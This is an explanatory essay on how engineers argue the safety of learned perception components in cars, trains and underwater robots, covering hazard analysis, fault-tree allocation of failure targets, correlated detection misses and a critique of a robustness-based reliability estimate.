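# Explanations, reliability estimates and safety arguments for machine-learning components in autonomous systems

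## Why learned components need a different kind of safety evidence

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers choose a model, such as a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples they have chosen. Cars, trains, vessels and spacecraft use such components mainly to perceive their surroundings. For example, an object detector identifies and locates the people, vehicles and signs in a camera image. Someone has to show that the whole system is safe enough with this component in it, and the methods engineers developed for ordinary software are only partly sufficient. Three other tools help: statistical estimates of how often the component fails, methods that explain its outputs, and structured safety arguments that connect the evidence to a claim about the system.

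### A person in the road

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla Model Y struck and killed a 71-year-old woman on an Arizona highway. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), she had got out of her car in sun glare to help direct traffic after an earlier accident, and the Tesla approached at speed with its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) engaged. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires a human driver to supervise it. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

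The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has looked into nine crashes, including this one, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD either did not recognise the poor visibility in the crashes under review or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA's summary does not establish whether the detector missed the woman or registered her too late. A lawsuit over her death was settled (Chen, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026), so that case will not resolve the question either.

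Safety engineers would start from the hazard. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, treat a hazard as a condition of the whole system that can lead to an accident in certain surroundings. Here the hazard is a car that does not slow down for a person in its path. A missed detection is a component failure that can contribute to this hazard, but either can occur without the other. A detector can miss someone on a distant pavement without creating any danger, and a car with a perfect detector can still fail to slow down because its brakes are bad.

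Reliability concerns the probability of any kind of failure, while safety concerns the failures that can hurt someone. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a traffic-light classifier. Calling a red light green is a safety-critical error, while calling a green light red only reduces performance. The same statistics apply to both, so a reliability estimate can support a safety claim once someone has decided which errors to count.

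The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work, such as road types, weather and lighting. In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, the control engineer George Pappas observes that safety engineers restrict this domain to reach a given level of safety, whereas machine-learning researchers want a model that generalises across all environments. Low sun is hard to exclude from any domain that contains roads. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the regulator to Tesla, describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common in driving.

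A domain defines which conditions can occur, but not how often. Their frequencies come from the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs that the component will meet in use. The failure probability per input is the chance that the component errs on the next input drawn from this profile. Dong and colleagues call it *pmi*, for probability of misclassification per random input.

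An experiment by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety shows how much depends on the profile. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night, and varied its clothing and the street lighting. The Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of its trials, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. The Honda and the Mazda both slowed for plain black clothing under some lighting, but neither slowed at all when the mannequin wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, which make a walking person easier for human drivers to recognise. *AAA*, in AASHTO Journal, reports a similar finding by the American motoring association of that name. Night-time avoidance in its tests rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, but high-visibility clothing could either improve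 avoidance or prevent detection completely.

A detector's failure probability depends on its operational profile, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a detector misses every pedestrian wearing reflective strips and one in a thousand of the others. If one pedestrian in ten thousand wears strips, the failure probability per pedestrian is about 0.0011, of which pedestrians with strips account for only 0.0001. Near a roadworks site where half the pedestrians wear strips, the same detector's failure probability is 0.5005.

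### How engineers assure ordinary software

To build the program that controls a car's anti-lock brakes, a team writes down what the program must do, turns that into a design, writes the code and tests the pieces as it joins them. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes how developers of critical systems define safety requirements and refine them at each stage. They keep a trace from every requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it. Reviewers check the code against the requirements. Testers measure structural coverage, the share of the program's statements and branches that the tests have executed, because a branch that no test has reached could behave unexpectedly.

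None of these steps yields a failure rate. Hardware wears out at random, and an engineer can count failures in a thousand identical valves. Software errors are systematic, meaning that the program goes wrong every time it gets the same input in the same state. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that software developers should meet a safety integrity level (SIL, a grade of required risk reduction) by applying increasingly rigorous techniques rather than by measuring random failures.

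Even a deterministic program has a probability of failure once someone has specified its operational profile, which describes how often different inputs occur in use. Dong and colleagues note that testing on this basis is established practice for conventional software and is supported by industry standards. Developers could treat such testing as secondary as long as they could also read the program.

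Requirements tracing, code review and structural coverage provide little useful safety evidence for a learned detector. The first problem is that nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what a person looks like. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) notes that a system that learns a task from data has objectives that nobody has directly defined. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019) calls the lack of a complete specification of the intended function the semantic gap. A requirement such as "recognise a person in reflective clothing" also can't be traced to the code, because no line of code or single weight in the network corresponds to it. Reviewing the weights doesn't solve this because, as McDermid, Jia and colleagues point out, the model's structure may not match any feature that a human would use. Structural coverage is almost worthless as evidence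 because every image in a typical network passes through the same sequence of multiplications and additions, so a single test image can execute nearly all of the code.

Much existing safety work still applies to systems with learned components. The camera driver, the brake controller and the library that runs the network are ordinary programs, and engineers can assure them with conventional methods. The search for hazards and single points of failure also carries over, which is why McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues want to supplement established safety engineering rather than replace it. However, according to *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), conventional functional safety standards have traditionally failed to address the particular characteristics of machine-learning software.

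### The 4+1 principles

Hawkins and colleagues identified four principles common to the software standards for aircraft, railways, cars and general industry, although these standards share little terminology. A fifth principle, about confidence, applies to all of the other four, so the set is called "4+1". The principles don't refer to code, so they apply unchanged to a learned component, but the evidence a developer can offer for each one is different.

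| Principle | Evidence for ordinary software | What is missing for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards | Hazard analysis, then a requirement against each dangerous software failure | A complete specification of what the component must recognise |
| 2. Maintain the intent of the requirements as they become more detailed | A trace from requirement to design to code | A detailed level that a person can read; training data and labels take its place |
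| 3. Satisfy the requirements | Tests, expert review, formal proof | Grounds for extending a test result to inputs outside the test set |
| 4. Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software | Analysis of design decisions and of coding errors | A design that an analyst can search for side effects |
| 4+1. Match confidence to the software's contribution to system risk | More rigorous techniques at higher integrity levels | Agreed techniques that bring a known gain in confidence |

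Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the second principle, which is easy to underrate, with an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The high-level requirement that spoilers and thrust reversers deploy only on the ground was sound. Roughly, the software counted the aircraft as on the ground when each main landing gear bore over 12 tons or, for the spoilers alone, when the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft landed banked, on one gear, and the runway was so wet that the wheel slid without spinning up. Neither condition held, so the software, following its specification exactly, did not activate the braking in time, and two people died.

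After such an accident, an investigator can read the two conditions and see where they differed from the intent. A pedestrian detector may contain the equivalent of the 12-ton rule, such as a dependence on an unbroken human outline, but no engineer wrote it and no document records it. Kidd and Spivey suspected a similar problem, that the strips on black clothing looked like a segmented form, but they could not tell why the two cars failed to respond. They tested whole vehicles, two of which also had radar, so the fault may not be in the camera's detector.

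The difficulty with the third principle is generalisation. Testers of ordinary software can often argue that inputs which take the same path through the code will be treated the same way, but this argument does not work for neural networks. McDermid, Jia and colleagues mention image classifiers that make mistakes when noise too faint for a human to see is added. This is why there is interest in local robustness, the extent to which a component's output stays the same under small changes to a given input.

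Under the "+1" principle, confidence in the software need only match the risk it carries. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, a computerised protection system shares its job with a hard-wired one. Engineers judged the two sufficiently independent in how they fail, so the computerised system could meet a lower integrity requirement than it would have had to meet alone. A runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that triggers a fallback when the learned component's output is unreliable, could justify a similar reduction in a car only if its failures were sufficiently independent of the component's. In a car with only cameras, the monitor presumably works from the same images as the detector, so glare could defeat both at once.

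Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, trace gaps in assurance to the underlying causes of uncertainty in safety arguments for AI-based autonomous systems. They suggest that a combination of extensions to conventional methods "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps, a much weaker claim than parity with conventional safety-critical systems. AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing the safety of learned components, and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, are two attempts at such extensions.

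### What each tool contributes

A reliability estimate measures how often a component fails. It partly makes up for the missing specification, since testers can label a sample of images correctly without being able to define a person. But the estimate holds only for the operational profile it is based on, and it doesn't explain why the component fails. Even a simple crash rate requires both an accurate crash count and the distance driven. Nine crashes mean little without the distance, so in its letter to Tesla the regulator requests monthly mileage for each driving mode. The crash count may also be too low, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that, in the regulator's view, could have led to under-reporting.

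An explanation method produces an account of why a model gave an output, for example a heatmap that marks the parts of an image that most influenced the result. McDermid, Jia and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which concern the model as a whole. For the Honda and the Mazda, a heatmap of the missed frames might show whether the strips broke up the outline, and a test team could then photograph more people in strips, but the heatmap could not show how many such people the cars will meet. Explanation methods are also often approximations, so an explanation can look sensible and still be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes what the model computes. McDermid and colleagues stress that even a faithful explanation describes a decision without supplying good reasons for it, and that any justification has to go back to the choices people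 made in development.

A safety argument, or safety case, provides that justification. It is a structured, reviewable argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The two common graphical notations, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), differ mostly in vocabulary.

| Element | In CAE | In GSN | Example for a pedestrian detector |
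|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claim | Goal | The detector misses people in the car's path less often than the target allows |
| Argument | Argument | Strategy | Estimate the failure probability from a sample of road images |
| Evidence | Evidence | Solution | Test results on the sample |
| Assumption | Side-claim, when it needs its own justification | Assumption | The sample matches the operational profile |

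A full argument breaks the top claim, that the car is acceptably safe, into claims about braking, planning and perception, then breaks each of these down further until evidence can support the resulting claims directly. I expect most arguments about learned components to be weakest at the last row of the table, and writing it out as a separate element at least gives a reviewer something to challenge. The notation cannot make the evidence true, though, and an argument based on a biased sample is still bad even if its diagram is tidy.

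So each tool can correct a weakness in another. If an explanation reveals that the detector depends on clothing, the statistician can sample by clothing. The reliability estimate then shows whether this dependence matters given how often different clothing appears on real roads, and the safety argument records the assumptions behind both the explanation and the estimate.

### Where the combination came from

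Safety arguments have been used in regulation longer than reliability estimates or explanations. Safety cases have been widely used in Europe for decades, and Dong and colleagues note that they are mandatory for nuclear energy in the UK. British railways have required them since the 1990s, and French railway law has a related requirement that a new system be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Safety arguments came later to software, because most software standards prescribed development processes for each integrity level. *Software Safety Arguments* proposed an evidence-based alternative, largely independent of the development process, and described its own views as "rather unconventional". Reliability estimates come from software reliability engineering, where John Musa set out the operational profile as a working method in 1993. The measure *pmi* adapts an older one, the probability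 of failure on demand, to classifiers. Explanation research grew quickly from about 2016, when Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME, which explains one output of any classifier by fitting a simple model around it.

These lines of research came together around 2021. McDermid, Jia and colleagues argued that explanation methods can contribute to assurance, by which they mean justified confidence in a critical system. Dong and colleagues combined robustness tests with an operational profile to estimate *pmi*, and built a CAE safety case around the result. Their procedure starts, well before any test of the network, by analysing what could go wrong in the whole vehicle, because that analysis determines how small the failure probability has to be.

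## Turning a system hazard into a failure target for the component

Dong and colleagues analysed an autonomous underwater robot that they simulated in a wave tank. It follows waypoints, inspects objects such as pipes and gas tanks, and then docks in a cage. It recognises objects with a stereo camera and YOLOv3, an object-detection network, and also carries a sonar. The analysis starts from what asset owners, inspection companies and regulators want from a mission. Four of these requirements involve the detector: the vehicle should recognise every asset on its inspection list, collide with nothing, keep a minimum distance from each asset and dock safely.

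### From guide words to a fault tree

To find out how a mission could lose these properties, the team ran a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry of the 1970s. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the method's four steps using the same vehicle. A group of specialists agrees on the scope and draws the system as nodes with flows between them. They then look for ways each node could deviate from the design intent, and record the hazards, causes and mitigations for each deviation. To keep the search mechanical, they combine an attribute of the node with a guide word, such as "no", "more", "part of" or "too late", and ask what the combination would mean.

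For the flow of images from the camera to the classifier, combining "no" with "action" gives the case where no images arrive, so the vehicle does nothing. The current then pushes it off course, which the team recorded as the hazard "erratic trajectory". The mitigations include an acoustic guidance system that doesn't need the camera, and a rule that the vehicle keeps the maximum safe distance when it is uncertain.

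Misclassification occurs one step later, in the flow from object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning. The attribute is the data value, and the guide word is "wrong value". Dong and colleagues list erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to assets, a collision and a failed inspection as possible consequences. One mitigation is a minimum reliability of the classifier for critical objects, and this is the first point where a number is required.

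Studying the vehicle alone doesn't reveal why the classifier makes mistakes, so Qi and colleagues repeat the exercise on the development process and on the network's internal layers. The guide words need new meanings there. "Less", which might mean too little water in a chemical plant, means too little data. Problems at these levels, such as low accuracy caused by labelling mistakes, can't hurt anyone directly, so Qi and colleagues call them latent hazards.

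A HAZOP table contains no probabilities, and one deviation can have several causes and consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore rewrite the results as chains of events. One chain leads from misclassifying an asset, through three intermediate events, to losing a safe distance. They then combine the chains into a fault tree, a diagram with the unwanted outcome (the top event) at the top and component failures (the basic events) at the bottom, connected by logic gates. The event above an OR gate occurs if any input occurs, so small probabilities roughly add up. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all inputs occur, so the probabilities multiply if the inputs are independent.

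Engineers can use the fault tree to calculate the probability of the top event from those of the basic events, or they can start with a tolerable probability for the top event and divide it among the components. They can divide it in more than one way, because a better sonar can make up for a worse camera. Dong and colleagues expect several rounds of what-if calculations, and possibly of retraining the network, before the probabilities are both tolerable and achievable.

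Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that recommended practice in civil aviation reserves the basic events of a fault tree for hardware failures and leaves out software errors. Pai still includes a neural network as a basic event because its operational profile gives it a failure probability.

### How safe the whole system has to be

The fault tree can only divide a target that has already been set. Regulators in different countries and industries have different rules for setting it, and Dong and colleagues review the main ones.

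ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") comes from British law. It requires the remaining risk to be as low as is reasonable given the cost and effort of reducing it further. Engineers may stop reducing the risk at that point, but two competent teams could stop at quite different levels. The French railway rule GALE ("globally at least equivalent") requires parity with existing systems. US medical device regulation has a similar test, "substantially equivalent". Both tests need a predecessor with a known record.

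Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) uses the natural death rate of the population group least likely to die as its reference point. A new system must not significantly increase the risk to that group. This gives a limit even when there is no earlier system to compare with, but it concerns human deaths, so it offers little guidance for a robot whose most likely accident is damage to a pipeline.

For many learned systems, Dong and colleagues think the most promising benchmark is average human performance. Studies of self-driving cars have considered targets such as being as safe as human drivers, or a hundred times safer, in deaths per mile, so choosing this benchmark still leaves the required level of safety open. For the underwater vehicle, the benchmark would be the performance of human divers and the operators of remotely controlled robots, who presumably did these inspections before. Historical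 data on their performance was lacking, so the case study doesn't put a number on the benchmark. Dong and colleagues urge manufacturers, operators and users to start collecting such data. Until they do, even a good estimate of the detector's failure probability can't be checked against a target.

Civil aviation has made more progress because its targets grew out of historical accident rates. Regulators link the permitted probability of a failure to the severity of its effect. In Pai's example, a "minor" failure condition, which at worst causes discomfort or slightly more work for the crew, may occur once in a thousand flight hours.

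### Dividing the target between a camera and a sonar

As an invented example of an allocation, suppose that an inspection vehicle must not come too close to an asset in more than 1 in 10,000 inspections, and that it does so only when both its camera and its sonar fail. If the sonar fails in 1 inspection in 100 and the two fail independently, the camera may fail in at most 1 inspection in 100, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

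Now suppose that 10% of camera failures also disable the sonar, for example because both depend on a computer that has overheated. If the camera fails with probability *p*, both fail with probability *p* × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or 0.109*p*. To keep this at 0.0001, *p* must be about 0.0009, or about eleven times stricter than before.

| Share of camera failures that also disable the sonar | Permitted camera failures per inspection |
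|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.0009 |
| 100% | 0.0001 |

At an overlap of 10%, a better sonar would barely help, because even one that never failed on its own would raise the camera's limit only to 0.001. Separating the two channels would help much more.

The car industry has a formal version of this trade. According to *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026), the functional safety standard ISO 26262 lets developers lower the requirements on redundant subsystems, and earlier work has done this at runtime by verifying that the subsystems are independent and diverse. A looser limit takes far less testing to demonstrate, so developers have a reason to be optimistic about independence. Reviewers should probably check the independence figure more closely than any other number in the allocation.

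The limit per inspection still has to be converted into a limit per asset. If the vehicle passes 20 assets on each inspection and the camera is allowed to fail in 1 inspection in 100, it can miss only about 1 asset in 2,000.

### From one image to one encounter

Developers usually measure a detector's performance image by image, while accidents happen over a whole encounter with a person or an object. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this gap with an earlier safety case template. The template's sample claims included that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. It had no argument for how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

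The component's failure target depends on how correlated its misses are. For example, suppose a detector misses a person in 10% of images, and the car has five images in which to detect them. If the misses are independent, the detector misses the person in all five with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector sees a given person either every time or never, the probability is 10%. The same miss rate per image can therefore produce failure rates per encounter that differ by a factor of 10,000.

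There are good reasons to expect misses to come in runs. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. As a correction, it proposes giving each tracked object a hidden property, "detectable" or "not detectable", and setting the chance of detection to zero for undetectable objects. Even a small share of such objects can greatly increase the chance of a run of misses. Suppose that 1% of people are undetectable and that the detector misses the others independently in about 9% of images. The average miss rate is still about 10%, but the car now misses about 1% of people in all five images, a thousand times more than if all misses were independent. A test on shuffled single images couldn't distinguish this detector from one whose misses are all independent.

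Pai works through a complete conversion for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign:

1. An existing fault tree allots missed signs a probability of 0.0004 per flight. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, which halves the limit to 0.0002.
2. The taxiing speed, the braking distance and the pilot's reaction time leave room for 12 images of each sign. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, so it fails when the network misses 7 or more.
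3. If misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of 7 or more misses in 12. It reaches 0.0002 when the miss rate per image is about 0.124.
4. Pai rounds this down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, at which the formula gives a failure probability of about 0.00005.

So a demanding target for the system becomes a fairly modest one for the network, which may miss the sign in one image out of ten. Nearly all of this relaxation comes from assuming that misses are independent across images. A network that fails on every image of one sign in ten, and detects the other signs in every image, also has a miss rate of 0.1, but it exceeds the limit per sign by a factor of 500.

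Pai acknowledges that successive video images are correlated, but argues that the formula only sets the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic, correlated sequences. This works if they test the limit per taxi operation directly. Pai also claims that the derived requirements represent the tolerable worst case, which seems too strong because correlated misses can be much worse than random ones. The limit per image is useful for rejecting poor networks early, but meeting it doesn't establish that the system is safe.

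Salay and colleagues build the correlation into the derivation. They start with a limit on crashes caused by misperception and divide it among dangerous scenarios, such as turning left across oncoming traffic. For each scenario they multiply three probabilities:

- that the scenario occurs;
- that the detector then produces a dangerous sequence of errors;
- that a crash follows.

They split the second probability further by conditions that affect perception, because the formula that connects single images to sequences can differ from one condition to another. For example, errors in locating an oncoming car may be independent from one image to the next if rain causes them, but will continue for as long as the car is in view if the reflectance of its surface causes them.

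The budget also needs a reserve for scenarios that nobody listed. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this reserve on a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, leaving 0.6% uncovered. They state that this assumes data on crashes caused by human drivers also applies to automated vehicles. That assumption is doubtful for learned detectors, as Kidd and Spivey's results with reflective strips suggest.

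Simulations also suggest that runs of missed detections matter more than the average detection rate. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle while its perception failed in controlled ways. The share of drives without a collision rose with the detection rate, but only up to a rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. A useful target for a detector would therefore limit how often it loses an object for longer than is safe.

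### Not all misses are equally grave

The same run of missed detections can be harmless or fatal, depending on where the person is. Salay and colleagues handle this by counting only errors that could contribute to a hazard, such as missed objects within 20 metres of the car. It also matters whether human assessors make this distinction, because people ultimately decide whether a detector is good enough.

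Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, tested this in three experiments, each with 33 laypeople. The participants saw 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks. Müller had added red highlights by hand to mark the people that an AI had supposedly detected. After each sequence, the participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. In the instructions, Müller told them explicitly that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger.

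In the first experiment, the average rating was 95.0 when the AI had found everyone, 66.2 when it had missed people who were hard to see, and 53.9 when it had missed people in plain view. Position had the largest effect. When the missed person was hard to see, the average rating was 36.3 if the person was in the train's path and less than 40 metres away, and 81.9 if the person was outside the path and more than 80 metres away. The other two experiments replicated this pattern with new participants.

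The second experiment added false alarms, such as a highlighted safety vest. Participants rated false alarms 78.8 on average and misses 65.3. But in Müller's comparison of cases outside the train's path, participants rated misses lower than false alarms only at close range.

Participants also judged sequences more harshly than single images. When the AI missed a person in plain view, the individual images received an average rating of 69.0, while the whole sequence received 53.9. Missing the person in two of the ten images lowered the sequence's rating less than missing them in three, but beyond three the number of images made no significant difference. This fits the idea that a short gap in detection is tolerable and a longer one is not, although participants may only have been distinguishing roughly between "sometimes" and "often".

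These ratings measure how grave a miss seems, not how much harm it would do. Experts might also answer differently, and some factors varied together in the images, such as group size and the danger of the location. Still, an effect of 45 points on a 100-point scale, against explicit instructions, is hard to dismiss. Müller is concerned that auditors may assess collision avoidance when they are supposed to assess person detection. The simplest remedy is to put the danger into the requirement, with a strict limit for people on the tracks within braking distance and a looser one for people far from the tracks. Auditors then don't have to choose their own weights.

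### When there is no separate detector

Everything so far assumes that engineers can assign a numerical failure target to a distinct component, which is standard practice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how each learned component, such as a pedestrian detector or a lane-keeping function, receives its own safety requirements based on its role in the system's hazards.

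An end-to-end driving model may have no such components, because a single network turns camera pixels into a driving command. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) points out that this design fits badly with ISO 26262, which allocates requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can enumerate. The fault tree shrinks to one basic event, "the model drives wrongly". A University of York (2022) white paper on gaps in assurance avoided the problem by excluding end-to-end uses of machine learning from its scope.

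Two more recent papers propose ways to divide the safety analysis of an end-to-end model into parts. *UniSTPA* (2025) extends system-theoretic process analysis, a method that looks for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts, to the model's internal layers and to every stage of its life from data collection to deployment. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, 2025) divides the safety argument for an end-to-end vehicle by phase of development, covering requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. However, a phase of development has no failure probability to enter in a fault tree, and it is hard to see how to define a failure of a single layer.

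Many end-to-end models do produce intermediate results. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) uses TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model whose obstacle detections and lane estimates are available to a separate safety layer. Engineers could set a failure target for those detections. However, the driving command need not depend on them, so the model might detect a pedestrian correctly and still not stop. Such a target is therefore of little use unless the safety layer can act on the detections.

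*Testing Between the Test Cases* instead bounds the behaviour of the whole path from perception to control, so it needs no internal boundary. The evidence comes from a simulator with two roads, one camera and steering as the only learned command. Even in this small setup, a steering policy passed when the bound was computed only for the tested conditions, although its worst case lay at a strength between them. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most public work on end-to-end driving models still reports better benchmark results rather than formal guarantees. It expects practical systems to need mechanisms that constrain or monitor the learned planner at runtime.

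The objection is right about allocation inside the model, but the model as a whole can still have a target. Hazard analysis can still determine how often a car may fail to slow down for a person, and testers can count such failures per encounter without knowing the network's structure. However, the developer loses the AND gate. If the inspection vehicle in the earlier example used one network for both camera and sonar data, that network would have to meet the full target of 1 failure in 10,000 inspections, which is a hundred times stricter than the camera's limit when paired with an independent sonar. A separate collision-avoidance system could allow a somewhat less strict target, to the extent that it doesn't fail at the same moments as the network.

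## Estimating failure probability from operating conditions and local robustness

Once the fault tree has produced a limit, such as one missed asset in 2,000, the trained network has to be checked against it. The direct way is to label images from real operation and count the mistakes, but stricter limits require more images. Dong and colleagues try to learn more from each image by also measuring how often the classifier goes wrong on slightly altered copies of it. They combine these local results with an estimate of how often such images occur. A workshop paper, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), introduced the method, and Dong and colleagues published the full version online in November 2022.

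### From an integral to a weighted sum

Let M(x) be the class that the network assigns to an input x, y(x) the true class, and Op(x) the probability density of the operational profile at x. The failure probability per input, λ, is then

λ = ∫ 1[M(x) ≠ y(x)] · Op(x) dx

The bracket equals 1 where the network is wrong and 0 where it is right, so the integral is the total probability of the inputs the network gets wrong.

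Nobody can calculate this integral for a real camera, because the true class and the density are unknown for almost all possible images. Dong and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into small cells that don't overlap. Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network errs on an input from that cell. Each cell contributes the product of the two to the integral, so

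λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

The earlier example of pedestrians with and without reflective strips has two cells, so the sum is 0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.001, or about 0.0011.

Local robustness is evidence about λᵢ but doesn't determine it. A classifier that outputs "green" for every image in a cell is perfectly robust there, even if the light is red. Dong and colleagues use "astuteness" to mean being both robust and correct, and λᵢ measures the lack of it. Estimating λᵢ therefore requires the true class of every cell.

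### Four steps on a unit square

The main worked example comes from a student competition that Siemens held in 2021. An assessor chooses a region of the unit square and a probability distribution, draws points from the distribution, and labels each point red if it lies in the region and green otherwise. Contestants train a classifier on these points and must justify an upper bound on the probability that it misclassifies the next point. Siemens suggests that a bound of 1 in 1,000 or lower could be sufficient for safety-related uses, and that safety-critical uses need much lower bounds. The problem is deliberately simple, on the reasoning that anyone who can't solve it is unlikely to succeed with camera images.

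Dong and colleagues first choose cells small enough that none contains data points of both classes. They measure the distance between two points by the larger of the two coordinate differences, and find that the closest red and green points are 0.004013 apart. They therefore use cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.

The second step estimates the operational profile. Kernel density estimation places a bell-shaped curve on each data point and averages the curves. Multiplying the density at a cell's centre by the cell's area, 0.000016, gives Opᵢ. This step doesn't need labels, so an operator could use recordings from vehicles in service.

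Next, the team draws random points from each cell and counts how often the classifier's answer differs from the cell's true class. The team takes the true class from the label of the data points in the cell or, if there are none, from the classifier's most frequent answer there. If later data show both classes in one cell, the team sets λᵢ to 1, the worst possible value.

The last step combines the estimates. If they are all independent, the mean and variance of λ are

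E[λ] = Σ E[λᵢ] · E[Opᵢ]

V[λ] = Σ ( E[λᵢ]² · V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² · V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] · V[Opᵢ] )

The first term in the variance covers uncertainty about how often a cell occurs, which matters only where the classifier makes mistakes. The second term covers sampling noise in the error rate, which matters most in cells that occur often. A 97.5% upper bound is the mean plus 1.96 standard deviations.

Six assumptions support these steps, and a seventh applies to the version for images.

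| Assumption | Effect if it is false |
|---|---|
| 1. The true class is stable within some distance, which the data are sufficient to estimate | Cells may straddle a boundary unnoticed |
| 2. The data set follows the operational profile | The weights are wrong, in either direction |
| 3. All points in a small enough cell have the same true class | Errors near the boundary go uncounted or correct answers count as errors |
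| 4. The classifier beats random guessing in every cell | The estimate is too low |
| 5. Inputs are evenly distributed within a cell | The error rate in the cell is wrong, in either direction |
| 6. The estimates for all cells are independent | The upper bound is usually too close to the mean |
| 7. For images, the choice of cells to test causes nearly all the uncertainty | The upper bound is too close to the mean |

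### Why the estimate falls below the test error

Dong and colleagues applied the method to the Siemens example and to two more synthetic data sets, one sparse and one dense.

| Data set | Cells | Test error | Average error over all cells | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 250 × 250 | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 |
| Sparse data | 250 × 250 | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 |
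| Dense data | 500 × 500 | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 |

In the Siemens example, weighting the cells by the profile gives a result 64% higher than averaging them equally. This is because the boundary between the classes, where errors tend to occur, runs near the middle of the square, where inputs are most frequent.

The estimate is still less than a third of the test error. Dong and colleagues take the low average over the cells as a sign that the classifier is robust, and describe their estimate as a middle point that represents reliability under the profile. But if the test points come from the operational profile, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of λ, and the two figures should differ only by chance. With 1,000 test points, for example, the standard error of the test result would be about 0.004, and the gap of 0.013 would be about three times that.

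The most likely reason for the gap is the rule for empty cells. A data set of 10,000 points could occupy at most 16% of the 62,500 cells. In the empty cells, the classifier's own answers determine what counts as correct, so the method measures only robustness there. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the method records an error rate of zero when the true rate is 1. With two classes, the recorded rate in an empty cell can never exceed one half.

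The fourth assumption rules this situation out, because a classifier that is wrong throughout a cell does worse than random guessing there. But the procedure doesn't check the assumption, and the type of classifier makes it less plausible. According to TACPSLab's *ReAsDL*, the published code for the method, the models for the two-dimensional data are random forests. These combine the votes of many decision trees, and their output is constant within rectangles of the square. A tiny cell will often lie entirely inside one rectangle, so the classifier is either right everywhere in the cell or wrong everywhere.

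A few wrong labels could explain the gap. If the classifier is wrong throughout empty cells that together receive 1.3% of the inputs, the true value of λ is about 0.018, the same as the test error. The other two data sets fit this explanation. The test error is almost ten times the estimate for the sparse data but only 1.5 times for the dense data, where the classifier had more examples to learn from and presumably mislabels fewer entire areas.

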